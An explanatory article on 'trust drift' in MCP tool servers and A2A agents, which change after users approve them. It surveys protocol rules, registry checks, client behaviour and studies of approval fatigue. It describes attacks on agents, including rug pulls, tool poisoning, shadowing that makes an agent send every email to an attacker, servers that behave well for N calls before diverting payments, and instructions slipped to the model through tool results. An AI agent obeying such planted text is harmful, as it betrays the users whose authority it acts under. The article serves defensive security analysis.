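# Trust drift in MCP and A2A: tool servers and agents that change after they are approved

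## How MCP and A2A let an agent find and approve a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as looking up a record, editing a file or sending an email. The model only produces text, so other software carries out each step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting that software to the application that runs the model. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a whole job to another. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP, in August 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month when the current MCP specification was released on 28 July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

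Under both protocols, a user, a company or a program approves the tools and remote agents that an agent may use. This approval usually happens once, at installation or first contact. The operator of a tool or remote agent can later rewrite its code, reword the text that the model reads, move the service to another address or sell the business. Trust drift is the growing gap between what someone approved and what now runs under the same name.

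### One MCP connection, from listing to call

MCP has three roles, which are host, client and server. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and, according to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, handles consent and enforces security policy. A server is a program that offers tools, and the host creates a separate client for each server. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when the user adds a server for local files. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server gets only the part it needs.

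Suppose a fictional bookkeeping company, Harrow Billing, offers a server with one tool, `send_invoice`, and a small architecture office wants its AI assistant to use it. The office's client sends a `tools/list` request. Harrow's server answers with a tool definition:

```json
{
  "name": "send_invoice",
  "description": "Create an invoice and email it to a customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
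    "properties": {
      "customer_email": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_email", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool within that server, the description explains in ordinary language what the tool does, and the input schema defines the arguments a call may take. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations that describe the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host decides which servers count as trusted.

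The host then places the definition in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything. Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", meaning the model picks one based on the conversation and the definitions. Harrow's one-line description is therefore an input to the model as well as documentation for the office. If Harrow rewords it, the assistant may act differently even if the code stays the same.

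The rules for the next step, the user's approval, use capitalized keywords, as is conventional in protocol specifications. MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY an option. Under the current specification, there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show which tools the model can see and ask for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page notes that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level.

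A host may ask the user before every tool call, or it may offer to remember the answer. The `tools/list` and `tools/call` messages have no place to record what the user approved, so when a user clicks "always allow", the host's design determines whether it stores only the tool's name, such as `send_invoice`, or also the description and schema it displayed.

When the office needs to bill a customer, the model selects `send_invoice` with three arguments, and the client sends a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name, the arguments, and metadata about the protocol version and the client. The specification defines no field for the version of the tool definition that the model read, so nothing in the request ties the call to the text the user approved. Harrow's server runs whatever code it has at that moment and returns a result, such as "Invoice 1042 sent". It may first request more input,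 for instance through a form that the user fills in.

The client adds the tool's result to the model's context as text. Clients SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model. If the tool's definition includes an output schema, the server MUST return structured results that conform to it. The schema constrains only the format of a result, so a server can return a valid result that says "Invoice 1042 sent" even if no invoice was sent.

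### Local packages and remote addresses

Harrow can deliver its server as a local or a remote one. A local server is a package, a bundle of code that the office downloads from a public registry such as npm, PyPI or Docker Hub and runs on its own computer. A remote server runs on Harrow's machines, and the office has only its web address.

The choice largely determines who controls when the tool changes. A downloaded copy stays the same until something on the office's side fetches a newer one. If the tool runs behind a web address, Harrow can replace the program at any time, and the office receives nothing it could inspect. But even an invoicing package on the office's computer would almost certainly call Harrow's own service to do the real work, so Harrow would still control much of the tool's behaviour.

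Local servers carry an added risk because their code runs on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol (2025) warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". Some hosts install a local server with one click. For these, the Model Context Protocol proposal on client security requires the client to show a consent dialog with the exact, untruncated command and all its arguments before running anything. This is better than a bare "Install" button, but the user is still approving a command, which can fetch different code next month if it names the package without a version.

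The July 2026 specification loosened the connection further. Earlier versions began with a handshake and could keep a session open. The current version has neither, so each request is independent and a load balancer can send it to any of the operator's machines. Operators wanted this for reliability and scale. It makes trust slightly harder to maintain, because a host no longer has a session start at which it would naturally check the server again, and two calls a minute apart may reach machines running different builds.

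Under the same revision, the list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The list may still depend on the credentials in the request, and it may change over time. Two Harrow customers with different accounts can therefore see different tools without any breach of the rules, which limits how much they can learn by comparing their lists.

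### What the official registry stores and checks

The office may have found Harrow in a registry, a catalogue of servers. The MCP project announced an official registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and it is still in preview. *The MCP Registry* (Model Context Protocol) describes it as a store of metadata. The code itself stays in a package registry or behind the operator's address, and the official registry holds a `server.json` record that points to it.

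Such a record has a unique name, a version, the location of the package or the remote address, and instructions for starting the server. A sample record for an email server in the Model Context Protocol versioning guide has a title, a one-sentence description, a version number and one npm package, but no tool definitions. The client requests those definitions directly from the server, and they then enter the model's context, so the client can't use a record like this one to detect changes in them.

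The registry mainly checks names. A publisher either logs in through GitHub or proves control of a domain, and the method determines the form of the name. On the Model Context Protocol authentication page, a GitHub user called alice publishes under `io.github.alice/`, and a domain owner publishes under the domain with its parts reversed, as in `com.example/`. The registry also checks that the publisher controls any package in the record. In Glama (2026), a mirror of the official requirements, this check is listed as package ownership verification, and the method depends on the package type.

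The registry does not make this second check for remote servers. It confirms that a publisher controls the name but "does not verify that you control the remote URL", according to the Model Context Protocol page about remote servers. A stranger could list Harrow's address under a name the stranger controls. Several names may point to one address, and the maintainers warn against inferring ownership or endorsement from that.

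Each published record needs a new version string, and under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules nobody can alter the record afterwards. The publisher cannot withdraw it either, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is useful for a local package, because the record can give an exact package version, but a remote server's record fixes only an address. Harrow can publish version 1.0.0 and rewrite everything behind the address the next day, and the record will still be accurate.

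A program that follows the registry's "latest" label can end up on a release that its publisher never meant as an upgrade. The registry tries to parse each version string as a semantic version (major.minor.patch). If it can't, it marks that version as latest, regardless of what came before.

The registry leaves code scanning to the package registries and to aggregators, which are marketplaces that copy its records and may add ratings or checks. Hosts are supposed to read from those aggregators, which the maintainers expect to fetch new data perhaps once an hour. The maintainers remove malware, spam and broken servers, but the Model Context Protocol moderation policy warns that some may remain in the registry. The Model Context Protocol (2025) terms of service offer the registry "as is", with no guarantee of safety.

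This division of labour works better for packages than for remote servers. A server that exists only as an address has no package for npm or PyPI to scan. An aggregator could connect to the live server and look at its tools, but it would see only what the server offered that account on that day.

### How a client learns that a tool has changed

MCP's original mechanism for reporting tool changes is a notification called `notifications/tools/list_changed`. A server can declare in advance that it supports the notification by setting `listChanged` to true. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolsCapability*, part of the official C# documentation, explains that the server then sends the notification when it adds, removes or modifies a tool. The change can be as small as a reworded description. The TypeScript kit sends the notification automatically when a developer updates a description through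 the standard function, as the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* show.

The notification does not include what changed. A client has to request the list again to get the new version, and compare it with the old one to find the differences. *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that Cursor's command-line version ignored the notification and kept its old tool list until the user restarted the session. One user's report is weak evidence about clients in general, but it illustrates that a server can send the notification without the client acting on it.

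Since July 2026, a client gets these notifications only if it opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and selects the types it wants. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, the server must first acknowledge the request and list the types it agrees to send, and it must not send any others.

The same release added an expiry time. Every complete answer to `tools/list` now includes a number, `ttlMs`, for how many milliseconds the client may regard the list as fresh. In Model Context Protocol's *Caching* the test is:

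`now < t_received + ttlMs`

Here `t_received` is the client's local time when the answer arrived. Suppose Harrow's server sends 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and the office's client receives the list at 10:00. Harrow rewords `send_invoice` at 10:01. A client with an open stream should get a notification and discard its copy at once. A client without one can keep the old definition until 10:05. It may keep it longer if it doesn't need the list, because the rules discourage fetching in the background. If it then tries to fetch the list again and fails, it may go on using the stale copy.

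The server sets how long a client should rely on its cached copy, and the only stated limit is that this number cannot be negative. For an honest operator this is a performance setting, but it also lets a server decide how often a client that follows it checks for changes. A cautious client can ask sooner, since relying on the cached copy is only a recommendation.

| Rule in the July 2026 specification | Who it applies to | Force |
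|---|---|---|
| Keep a human able to refuse tool calls | Host | Recommended |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | Mandatory |
| Support change notifications for tools | Server | Optional |
| Send a notification when tools change, after declaring support | Server | Recommended |
| Open a stream to receive notifications | Client | Optional |
| Acknowledge a stream before sending notifications on it | Server | Mandatory |
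| Include `ttlMs` with the tool list | Server | Mandatory |
| Leave tools unchanged until `ttlMs` runs out | Server | No such duty |
| Fetch an expired list again at next use | Client | Recommended |

The mandatory rules in MCP mostly govern the form of messages. It is still only a recommendation that servers tell clients about a change and that clients act on it. Notification and human confirmation were already recommendations in the first version of the MCP tools page. The rules on tools and caching also don't require a host to compare a new definition with the one the user approved, or to ask the user again.

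Both mechanisms cover only the tool's definition. If Harrow changes its code so that `send_invoice` keeps a copy of every invoice for a third party, but leaves the name, description and schema alone, the tool list stays the same. The server has no list change to report in a notification, and a new `tools/list` request returns identical text.

### How an A2A agent finds another agent

In A2A, approval applies to a whole agent. Each agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file that by convention sits at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its operator's domain. If Harrow also ran a billing agent, the card would give the agent's name, description, provider and version, and the login methods it accepts. The `supportedInterfaces` list would give each address where the agent takes requests, along with the transport and protocol version used there. Other fields cover input and output types and optional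 features such as streaming. The card can also carry cryptographic signatures.

Clients choose an agent by the `skills` field in its card. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description, tags and sample requests. Harrow might list "Issue and chase invoices", with "Bill the Marlow project for March" as a sample request. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the card's data types, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" that covers behaviour the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy.

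A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways for an orchestrating agent, which splits up a job and delegates the parts, to get cards. It can fetch the file from a domain it already knows, search a registry, or use details that a developer has written into its configuration. A2A prescribes no standard interface for registries. Google's, for example, makes the skills searchable by keyword, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*.

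In outline, the office's orchestrator would then compare the job with the skills on each card, choose Harrow, and use the first interface on Harrow's list that it supports. It would log in, send the request in a message, and get back either a direct answer or a task with an identifier, whose status it can follow until the work finishes or fails. The orchestrator's developers decide how it weighs one card against another, but it relies on what each provider has written about itself, much as a model relies on an MCP description.

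The orchestrator gets less information than an MCP client would. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states a principle of opacity, under which agents cooperate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Harrow's billing agent may well call `send_invoice` over MCP, but the office's orchestrator would not see that tool or its definition, so it would have no opportunity to approve it.

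The discovery guide relies on ordinary web caching to handle changes to the card. The server should state how long a copy stays valid and attach an ETag, a short label for the current copy. When the copy expires, the client sends the label back and downloads the card only if the label has changed. The guide lets an operator derive the label from the card's version field or from a hash of its content. The hash is more reliable because it changes even if an operator edits a skill and forgets to raise the version number. With the version field, the label would stay the same after such an edit, and clients that check would keep the old card.

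### Trust on first use

Security engineers call this pattern trust on first use. One party accepts another at first contact, often without independent evidence, and afterwards assumes it is dealing with the same party. The standard example is SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. At the first connection, the SSH client displays a fingerprint of the server's public key and prompts the user to confirm. Many people type "yes" without checking the fingerprint. The client stores the key and compares it at every later login. If the key differs, the client prints a prominent warning and by default blocks the connection.

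The office takes the same risk when it first approves `send_invoice`, but has less protection afterwards. SSH checks at every login that the server's key hasn't changed. Neither the MCP rules on tools and caching nor the A2A discovery guide requires a client to make a comparable check against what the user first accepted. An encrypted web connection does show that responses come from whoever now controls Harrow's domain. A host could go further by keeping a copy of the approved definition and comparing later ones with it, much as SSH does with keys.

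Even then it would have the same limit as SSH's test. A host key identifies a machine, and the machine's administrator can replace every program on it without changing the key. Likewise, Harrow could prove on each call that it still runs the server and that the definition of `send_invoice` matches the one the office approved word for word, but the office would still not know what the code does with its invoices.

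## What counts as trust drift

To say when an approval has gone out of date, one first has to say what it covered. It helps to treat an approval as a record of five things: the tool definition, the code with its dependencies (the other software it relies on), the network address, the operator, and the behaviour seen so far. Trust drift exists if any of the five differs when the agent uses the tool:

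`drift at time t = (D_t ≠ D_0) or (C_t ≠ C_0) or (A_t ≠ A_0) or (O_t ≠ O_0) or (B_t ≠ B_0)`

The letters stand for the five parts in that order, with 0 marking the moment of approval and t the moment of the call. For an A2A agent, D is the agent card. The operator is whoever actually controls the server, so O changes if a thief takes over Harrow's account, even though Harrow's name stays on it. A plain comparison is not enough for B, because many legitimate tools give a different answer every day.

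In the `send_invoice` example, each part can change with little or no change in the others:

| Part | When the office approved it | At a later call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Three required arguments | A fourth, the customer's tax number |
| Code and dependencies | Harrow's program with version 4 of a PDF library | The same program with version 5 |
| Network address | A server under Harrow's own domain | A server under a hosting company's domain |
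| Operator | Harrow Billing | A company that has bought Harrow |
| Behaviour seen | Invoices show the office's bank account | Invoices show another account, because someone edited the stored customer data |

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested servers of the kind in the last row. The researchers ran the official MCP servers for files and for stored notes, keeping the program, description and schema the same and changing only part of the data behind them. The altered copies could be told apart from the originals only by their answers.

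The office will rarely hold the whole record. For instance, it never had the code of a remote server, though that code can still drift. Under this definition, drift means only that the old approval no longer describes the tool exactly. The change may be harmless, so someone still has to decide whether it matters.

### Why a server changes

The cause makes no difference to whether drift exists, but it affects what the office should do next and whether Harrow can help.

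Ordinary updates are probably the most common cause. Harrow's developers fix a bug, add a currency or move to a cheaper hosting company. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 370 servers in the official registry that had moved to a different host while keeping their names, and considered most of these moves routine. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

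A compromised maintainer account can produce the same outward signs. An attacker could steal the login of the person who publishes Harrow's package and release their own version. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a calculator server that passes review and turns harmful six months later, after an attacker takes over the maintainer's account. Harrow would also be a victim of such an attack and would presumably help repair the damage.

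A sale or a lapsed domain can put a new operator in charge. The old operator agrees to a sale but may not notice that a domain registration has expired. In another scenario from Shen and colleagues, an attacker buys the expired domain and puts up a different server, and every client connects to it. The web address that the office stored still matches, so comparing addresses would not reveal the change.

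Dependencies can change without any action by Harrow. Chen and colleagues recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 public servers and repeated the same requests over eleven weeks. After they reinstalled four of the servers at the same version numbers, three tools answered differently. The servers' shared software kit accepted any release of an input-checking library across two major versions, so reinstalling a server could fetch a different release of the library. Only the wording of error messages changed, but a harmful release could arrive the same way. A dependency can also be an online service. One tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. By day 55, its answers differed from the recorded ones by the maximum on the researchers' scale, although its version had not changed. The researchers suspected that the service it queries was the cause.

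In planned defection, the operator intends the harm before anyone approves the server. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of such servers, describes one that works normally until it has earned trust, then returns empty result lists that still satisfy the schema. The office cannot rely on such an operator's explanations or promises to fix the problem.

Some cases are hard to classify. Shen and colleagues describe the maintainer of a popular server who adds usage tracking that also collects users' API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in. Clients would receive the same code whether the maintainer had planned this long in advance or decided on it just before the update.

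### How the meaning of "rug pull" widened

*From Viral to Void* (2026) traces the term "rug pull" to the idiom "to pull the rug out from under someone", which means to withdraw support without warning. In this cryptocurrency fraud, a project's team attracts investors' money and then suddenly takes it out.

Shen and colleagues credit Invariant Labs, an agent-security company, with first identifying the MCP version of the rug pull. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, used the term narrowly, for a malicious server that changes its tool description after the client has approved it. The notice compared this to Python packages that turn harmful after publication. Within days, Willison (2025) quoted a similar warning by the writer Elena Cross that "MCP tools can mutate their own definitions after installation". On 11 April, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*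 (2025) presented a scanner that treated rug pulls and tool poisoning as separate dangers.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, extended the term "rug pull" from changes in a tool's text to changes in what the tool does. It defines a rug pull as a malicious change that the provider makes after the user consents. The change can affect the tool's functions, its access to data or the permissions it needs. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts uploading financial documents from the user's computer. The definition attributes the change to the provider, although the example also allows for an attacker who has broken into the server.

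The meaning of "rug pull" widened again in 2026. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) applies the term to A2A as well as MCP, and includes the removal of a function that users depend on. Shen and colleagues add rerouted addresses, compromised dependencies and small, individually harmless changes. Their calculator server had an honest maintainer at first, so a rug pull under their definition need not be planned from the start.

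All these definitions involve deliberate harm after approval, so a rug pull is one kind of trust drift. A client can detect the change by comparing the current version with the approved one, but this doesn't reveal the intent. Product claims are also hard to interpret because the term's meaning has shifted. A scanner that "detects rug pulls" may detect only changed descriptions, the April 2025 meaning, and would then miss the wallpaper tool if its description stayed the same.

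### Similar attacks without drift

An agent can leak data or follow a stranger's orders even though every server it uses is exactly as the user approved it.

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool definition, where the model reads them and the user usually doesn't. If Harrow's definition contains such instructions on the first day and the office approves it, later checks against the approved copy will find no change and miss the attack. If Harrow adds the instructions in the third month, the change is both tool poisoning and drift.

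In squatting, an attacker publishes a server or tool under a name close to a trusted one, and the office approves the impostor by mistake. The approval record is accurate, but it describes the wrong server. The term "tool poisoning" can cause confusion here because Bhatt and colleagues use it for a tool that poses as another, while Invariant Labs uses it for hidden instructions.

A server can also change how an agent uses another server's tools, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. Its researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. Text in the malicious tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. If that text had been added after approval, the malicious server would have drifted, and the emails would have been misdirected even though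 the email server had not changed.

An attacker can inject text into a document without controlling the server. A stranger plants instructions in a file, the tool returns the file unchanged, as the office approved it to do, and the model follows the instructions.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, a set of security tests for MCP, make a similar distinction formally. Their rule for servers, slightly shortened, is:

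`Execute(t) and Yields(t, r) ⇒ Verified(t) and not Violates(p, t, r)`

When a server runs a tool, someone must have verified that tool, and the response must not break the safety limits for the user's request. A rug pull breaks the first condition because the tool changed after it was verified. Tool poisoning, squatting, shadowing and injected text all break the second. A harmless update would also break the first condition, `Verified`, so it tests for drift whether or not the change is malicious.

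The difference matters when choosing a defence. Yang and colleagues report that two add-on defences stopped 56% and 64% of attacks through injected text, but only 4% and 13% of rug pulls. They ran each attack only 15 times per platform, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large.

### Hard cases for the definition

A weather tool's answers should change from day to day. Chen and colleagues found that a tool for current conditions reached the maximum distance from its recorded answers within 24 hours, and a forecast tool got about halfway there. Both registered as changed even though the researchers had allowed for each tool's normal variation between calls on the first day. B has to mean the relation between request and answer that the user relied on, because if it meant exact answers, every weather tool would drift overnight and the term would be useless. For a weather tool, the user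 relies on getting Lisbon's weather when asking about Lisbon.

Whether a tool's response matches the request is harder to check than a stored answer. One attack in *TrustShiftProbe* returns genuine data about something other than what the user requested. If a tool returned Porto's weather when asked for Lisbon's, the response would look normal to anyone without a second source.

Next, suppose Harrow corrects a spelling mistake in its description. D has changed, so this is drift, though trivial. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. If Harrow changed "amount in euros" to "amount in cents" and left the code alone, the model would start sending figures a hundred times too large. Comparing text finds every edit but doesn't show which ones matter. Kraishan's census has this problem because it counts any rewritten description as a "silent semantic" change, putting a spelling correction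 in the same class as a new instruction to the model. It is still safer to count the correction as drift and let a reviewer dismiss it in a few seconds than to exempt small edits.

A change of owner with identical code is harder to classify. Suppose a rival of the architecture office buys Harrow and leaves everything running. The text, code and behaviour all match the record, but the rival can now read every invoice that passes through Harrow's machines and decide what the program does in future. The office approved a business partner as well as a program, so O belongs in the definition. A change of owner matters less for a local package that never contacts its maker, at least until the next update.

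In the last case, the code never changes, but from the start it contains a condition that sends a copy of each invoice to a third party after 1 March. The definition, code, address and operator stay the same. Only B changes, and drift begins on 1 March. A careful reader could have found the condition in a local package before approving it, but nobody outside Harrow could have found it on a remote server. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes an Invariant Labs demonstration of the same trick, in which the server switched to a harmful description on its second launch.

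Here a comparison of code would always find a match. Behavioural tests would also pass until 1 March, and might keep passing afterwards, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect side effects that never appear in a response.

The weather tool and the dated invoice tool have the same structure. Both compute an answer `y = f(x, s)`, where `f` is the program, `x` is the request, and `s` is everything else the program consults, such as the clock, stored data or another service. Checking the code fixes `f`, but `s` can still change. The user wants the weather tool to depend on the date and would object if the invoice tool did, but comparing code or raw answers can't distinguish the two cases. Reviewers therefore have to judge a tool's behaviour, including its side effects, against a stated expectation of what it should do. Text and code are much easier to compare, and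 a change in either is a good reason to look again. But even if both match, the tool may still have a new owner, different data or a date check in its code.

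## Why one approval does not cover later behaviour

An approval is a judgement about a server at one moment, but the agent may rely on it for months. Most MCP clients treat the installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in March. The argument that this is unsafe has four premises:

1. Whoever approves a server can use only evidence from before the approval.
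2. The operator, or someone who takes over from the operator, can later change what runs.
3. No rule in MCP, A2A or the official MCP registry obliges anyone to show the user that change or to ask for approval again.
4. The agent goes on calling the server with the user's authority.

If these hold, approval alone gives the user no assurance at the time of a call, meaning no reason to rule out a harmful change rather than just think one unlikely. Most changes are probably routine, so an office that approved `send_invoice` in March and never checked it again would usually be fine, but it couldn't tell from the March approval whether the tool was still safe.

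### A server that behaves well for N calls

One response to the first premise is to review the server more thoroughly. This fails against a server that waits. Suppose Harrow's server handles the first N calls correctly and after that puts a different bank account on every invoice. A reviewer makes N test calls or fewer. Each response is exactly what an honest server would have returned, so whatever method the reviewer uses to reach a verdict from the responses:

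`P(pass | waiting server) = P(pass | honest server)`

A stricter method would reject more waiting servers, but it would reject honest ones at the same rate. Like the invoice tool with the date check, a waiting server can become harmful without an update. *TrustShiftProbe* used servers of this general kind to test monitoring.

A review is still worth doing. In a made-up example, 975 of 1,000 servers are honest, 20 misbehave from the first call and 5 misbehave only after the review. A review that catches all 20 cuts the office's chance of picking a harmful server from 2.5% to about 0.5%. But the other 5 pass, and the office cannot tell which of the remaining 980 servers they are.

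The reviewer could make more calls, but the server's author chooses N and the reviewer doesn't know it. The trigger also doesn't have to be a number of calls. If the server misbehaves only on invoices above a certain amount, no number of small test invoices will reveal it. Reading the code might reveal it, but only for a local package. The operator also loses little money by waiting, since customers pay for the honest calls.

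### What an operator has to lose

That honest income is also a reason to expect good behaviour. A company that steals from its customers loses them, so concern for its reputation might deter it even though a review can't detect its plans. How well this works depends on how much the company could steal compared with the honest income it would lose.

Suppose an operator earns 10 a month from a customer and values income one month away at 0.95 of the same income today. From next month on, the customer is worth:

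`10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190`

The operator collects this month's fee of 10 whether or not it steals, so a theft is profitable if it brings in more than 190, even if the customer is certain to notice and leave. If the amounts are in euros, diverting the payment of one architect's invoice would probably be enough.

A business with more customers has more future income to lose by cheating, but it can also steal from more customers at once. With 500 customers, Harrow's future income is worth 95,000, so cheating one of them would be foolish. However, one change on Harrow's machines affects all 500, and if Harrow steals from all of them at once, the break-even point is again 190 each.

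Under other assumptions the threshold is much lower:

| Who controls the server | Theft per customer that breaks even |
|---|---|
| An operator whose customers are certain to notice | 190 |
| An operator with a one-in-four chance of discovery | 47.50 |
| An operator who can return under a new name and regain the same income after three months without any | 27.10 |
| An operator who is about to close the business | 0 |
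| A thief who has taken over the operator's account | 0 |

The thief gives up nothing, because the future income belongs to Harrow. A sale can have a similar effect, because a buyer who planned to steal 500 from each customer could outbid an honest buyer, who would pay at most about 190 per customer for the business.

Legal penalties and income from other products both raise the threshold. Reputation is therefore a fair reason to trust a large, established company with small sums, but a poor reason to trust an anonymous account with an office's invoices.

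### Who can change a server after approval

An outsider may be able to take over an approved server without breaking into the operator's systems. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined 67,057 servers from six public registries and found widespread weaknesses that would let an outsider take over servers. On one registry, mcp.so, the sample configurations can expose a server owner's access token, which an attacker could use to insert malicious tool descriptions. Registries also link to code on sites such as GitHub, but do not keep checking who owns a link after listing it. If an owner gives up an account name on one of these sites, someone else may be able to claim it, and the registry's old link then leads to that person's code.

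Fixing the version solves part of the problem. If the office installs one exact version of a package and also fixes the versions of its dependencies, nobody outside the office can change that copy. The approval then keeps much of its value for a tool that does all its work on the office's computer, such as one that converts date formats, although the approved copy could already contain a delayed trigger.

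This doesn't help much with `send_invoice`, which depends on code running at Harrow. Li and Gao also list automatic updates among the host features that make attacks worse, because they let new tool text in after installation.

### What a change notification achieves

MCP's change notification gives the host a good moment to check the new definition, but the operator decides whether to send it, so a hostile operator can leave it out.

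Clients handle the notification differently, and the evidence comes mostly from users and vendors. Seuros' *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, a developer's blog post updated in February 2026, compares four clients. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, describe a change they made to the code editor Zed. Zapier, an automation company, tells its customers how to load new tools in each client. *Feature Request*, a thread on Cursor's forum, covers the Cursor editor, which Zapier now lists as Grok Build.

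| Client | When it loads a changed tool list | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zed | On notification | Sørnes and Zubiaga |
| Crush and Opencode | On notification | Seuros |
| Claude Code | On notification, from version 2.1.0 | Seuros |
| Codex | Not on notification, as of February 2026 | Seuros |
| Claude Desktop | At restart, or by itself within a few hours | Zapier |
| VS Code | When the user reloads the window or restarts | Zapier |
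| Cursor | Reliably only after a full quit | *Feature Request* |
| ChatGPT | When the user clicks "Refresh tools" | Zapier |

The entry for Claude Code is uncertain, because another thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, reports that Claude Code still ignores the notification.

A client that ignores the notification delays the new text without vetting it. Until the restart, the model uses Harrow's old description while Harrow's new code handles the calls. After the restart, the model reads the new description, but the office has learned nothing more about it during the delay. Sørnes and Zubiaga present automatic reloading as an improvement, and it is convenient, but it also removes this accidental delay.

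The office needs a warning, like SSH's, when the text no longer matches the approved version. In June 2025, Bhatt and colleagues described clients that show no new approval prompt as long as a tool's name and version look the same. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues found that clients still did not alert users when a definition changed. The same gap can affect a server's configuration, as in MCPoison, a flaw in Cursor.

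Some honest operators send the model new instructions outside the tool list. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes how a server can detect an out-of-date client and put these instructions in an ordinary tool result. When only the guidance to the model has changed, the model adjusts and "The user never knows." The operator does this to keep old clients working, but a host that checks for changes by comparing tool definitions would miss the instructions, and a hostile server could send its own the same way.

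Withdrawing a tool does not reliably stop its use. Li and Gao tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that a host could still call a tool that no longer existed, because the model had picked it from the earlier conversation.

### Whether anyone confirms the call

The agent keeps its access throughout. Desktop hosts run with the privileges of the person who installed them, as Li and Gao point out, so their tools can often reach that person's files and network. For remote services, the agent usually uses a token, a string that proves on whose behalf it is acting. Arcade, a vendor of software for agents, describes a workflow in which every request carries the user's token and an expired one "just refreshes silently". The office's permission can therefore renew automatically even if nobody has looked at Harrow since March.

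An old approval would matter less if a person checked every call. Many hosts never ask. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens by default to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source hosts and developer kits:

| Default | Hosts and kits |
|---|---|
| Ask the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decide from the tool's annotations | 1 |
| Let a language model decide | 1 |
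| No approval step | 32 |

None of the 16 developer kits has an approval step by default, and most leave the choice to whoever builds the application. But 16 of the 25 finished applications also have no approval step by default. The researchers then paired these applications with a sample of destructive tools, which can delete data, send messages or move money. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without any enforced human approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation.

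A host's defaults may also change after a user has chosen it. Li and Gao reported that Cline and the three other hosts they studied asked the user before each call. By November 2026, Yao and colleagues found no default approval step for MCP calls in Cline.

Yao and colleagues estimate that the unapproved share would drop to 5.4% if every host asked the user unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. But they assume honest servers, and a server that turns hostile can also rewrite its annotations. Users would also see many more prompts. For tools that the researchers' software wrongly classified as destructive, the share of pairs in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

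### Approval fatigue

More prompts can make each one less useful, because people who have to approve many requests gradually stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe.

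Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers' own data was not at risk, which may have made them careless, but that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't easily explain the decline.

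Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore be weak evidence of how much a user trusts a tool.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options "silently widen the trusted surface". If a host stores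 that choice under the tool's name alone, the choice also covers every later version of the tool.

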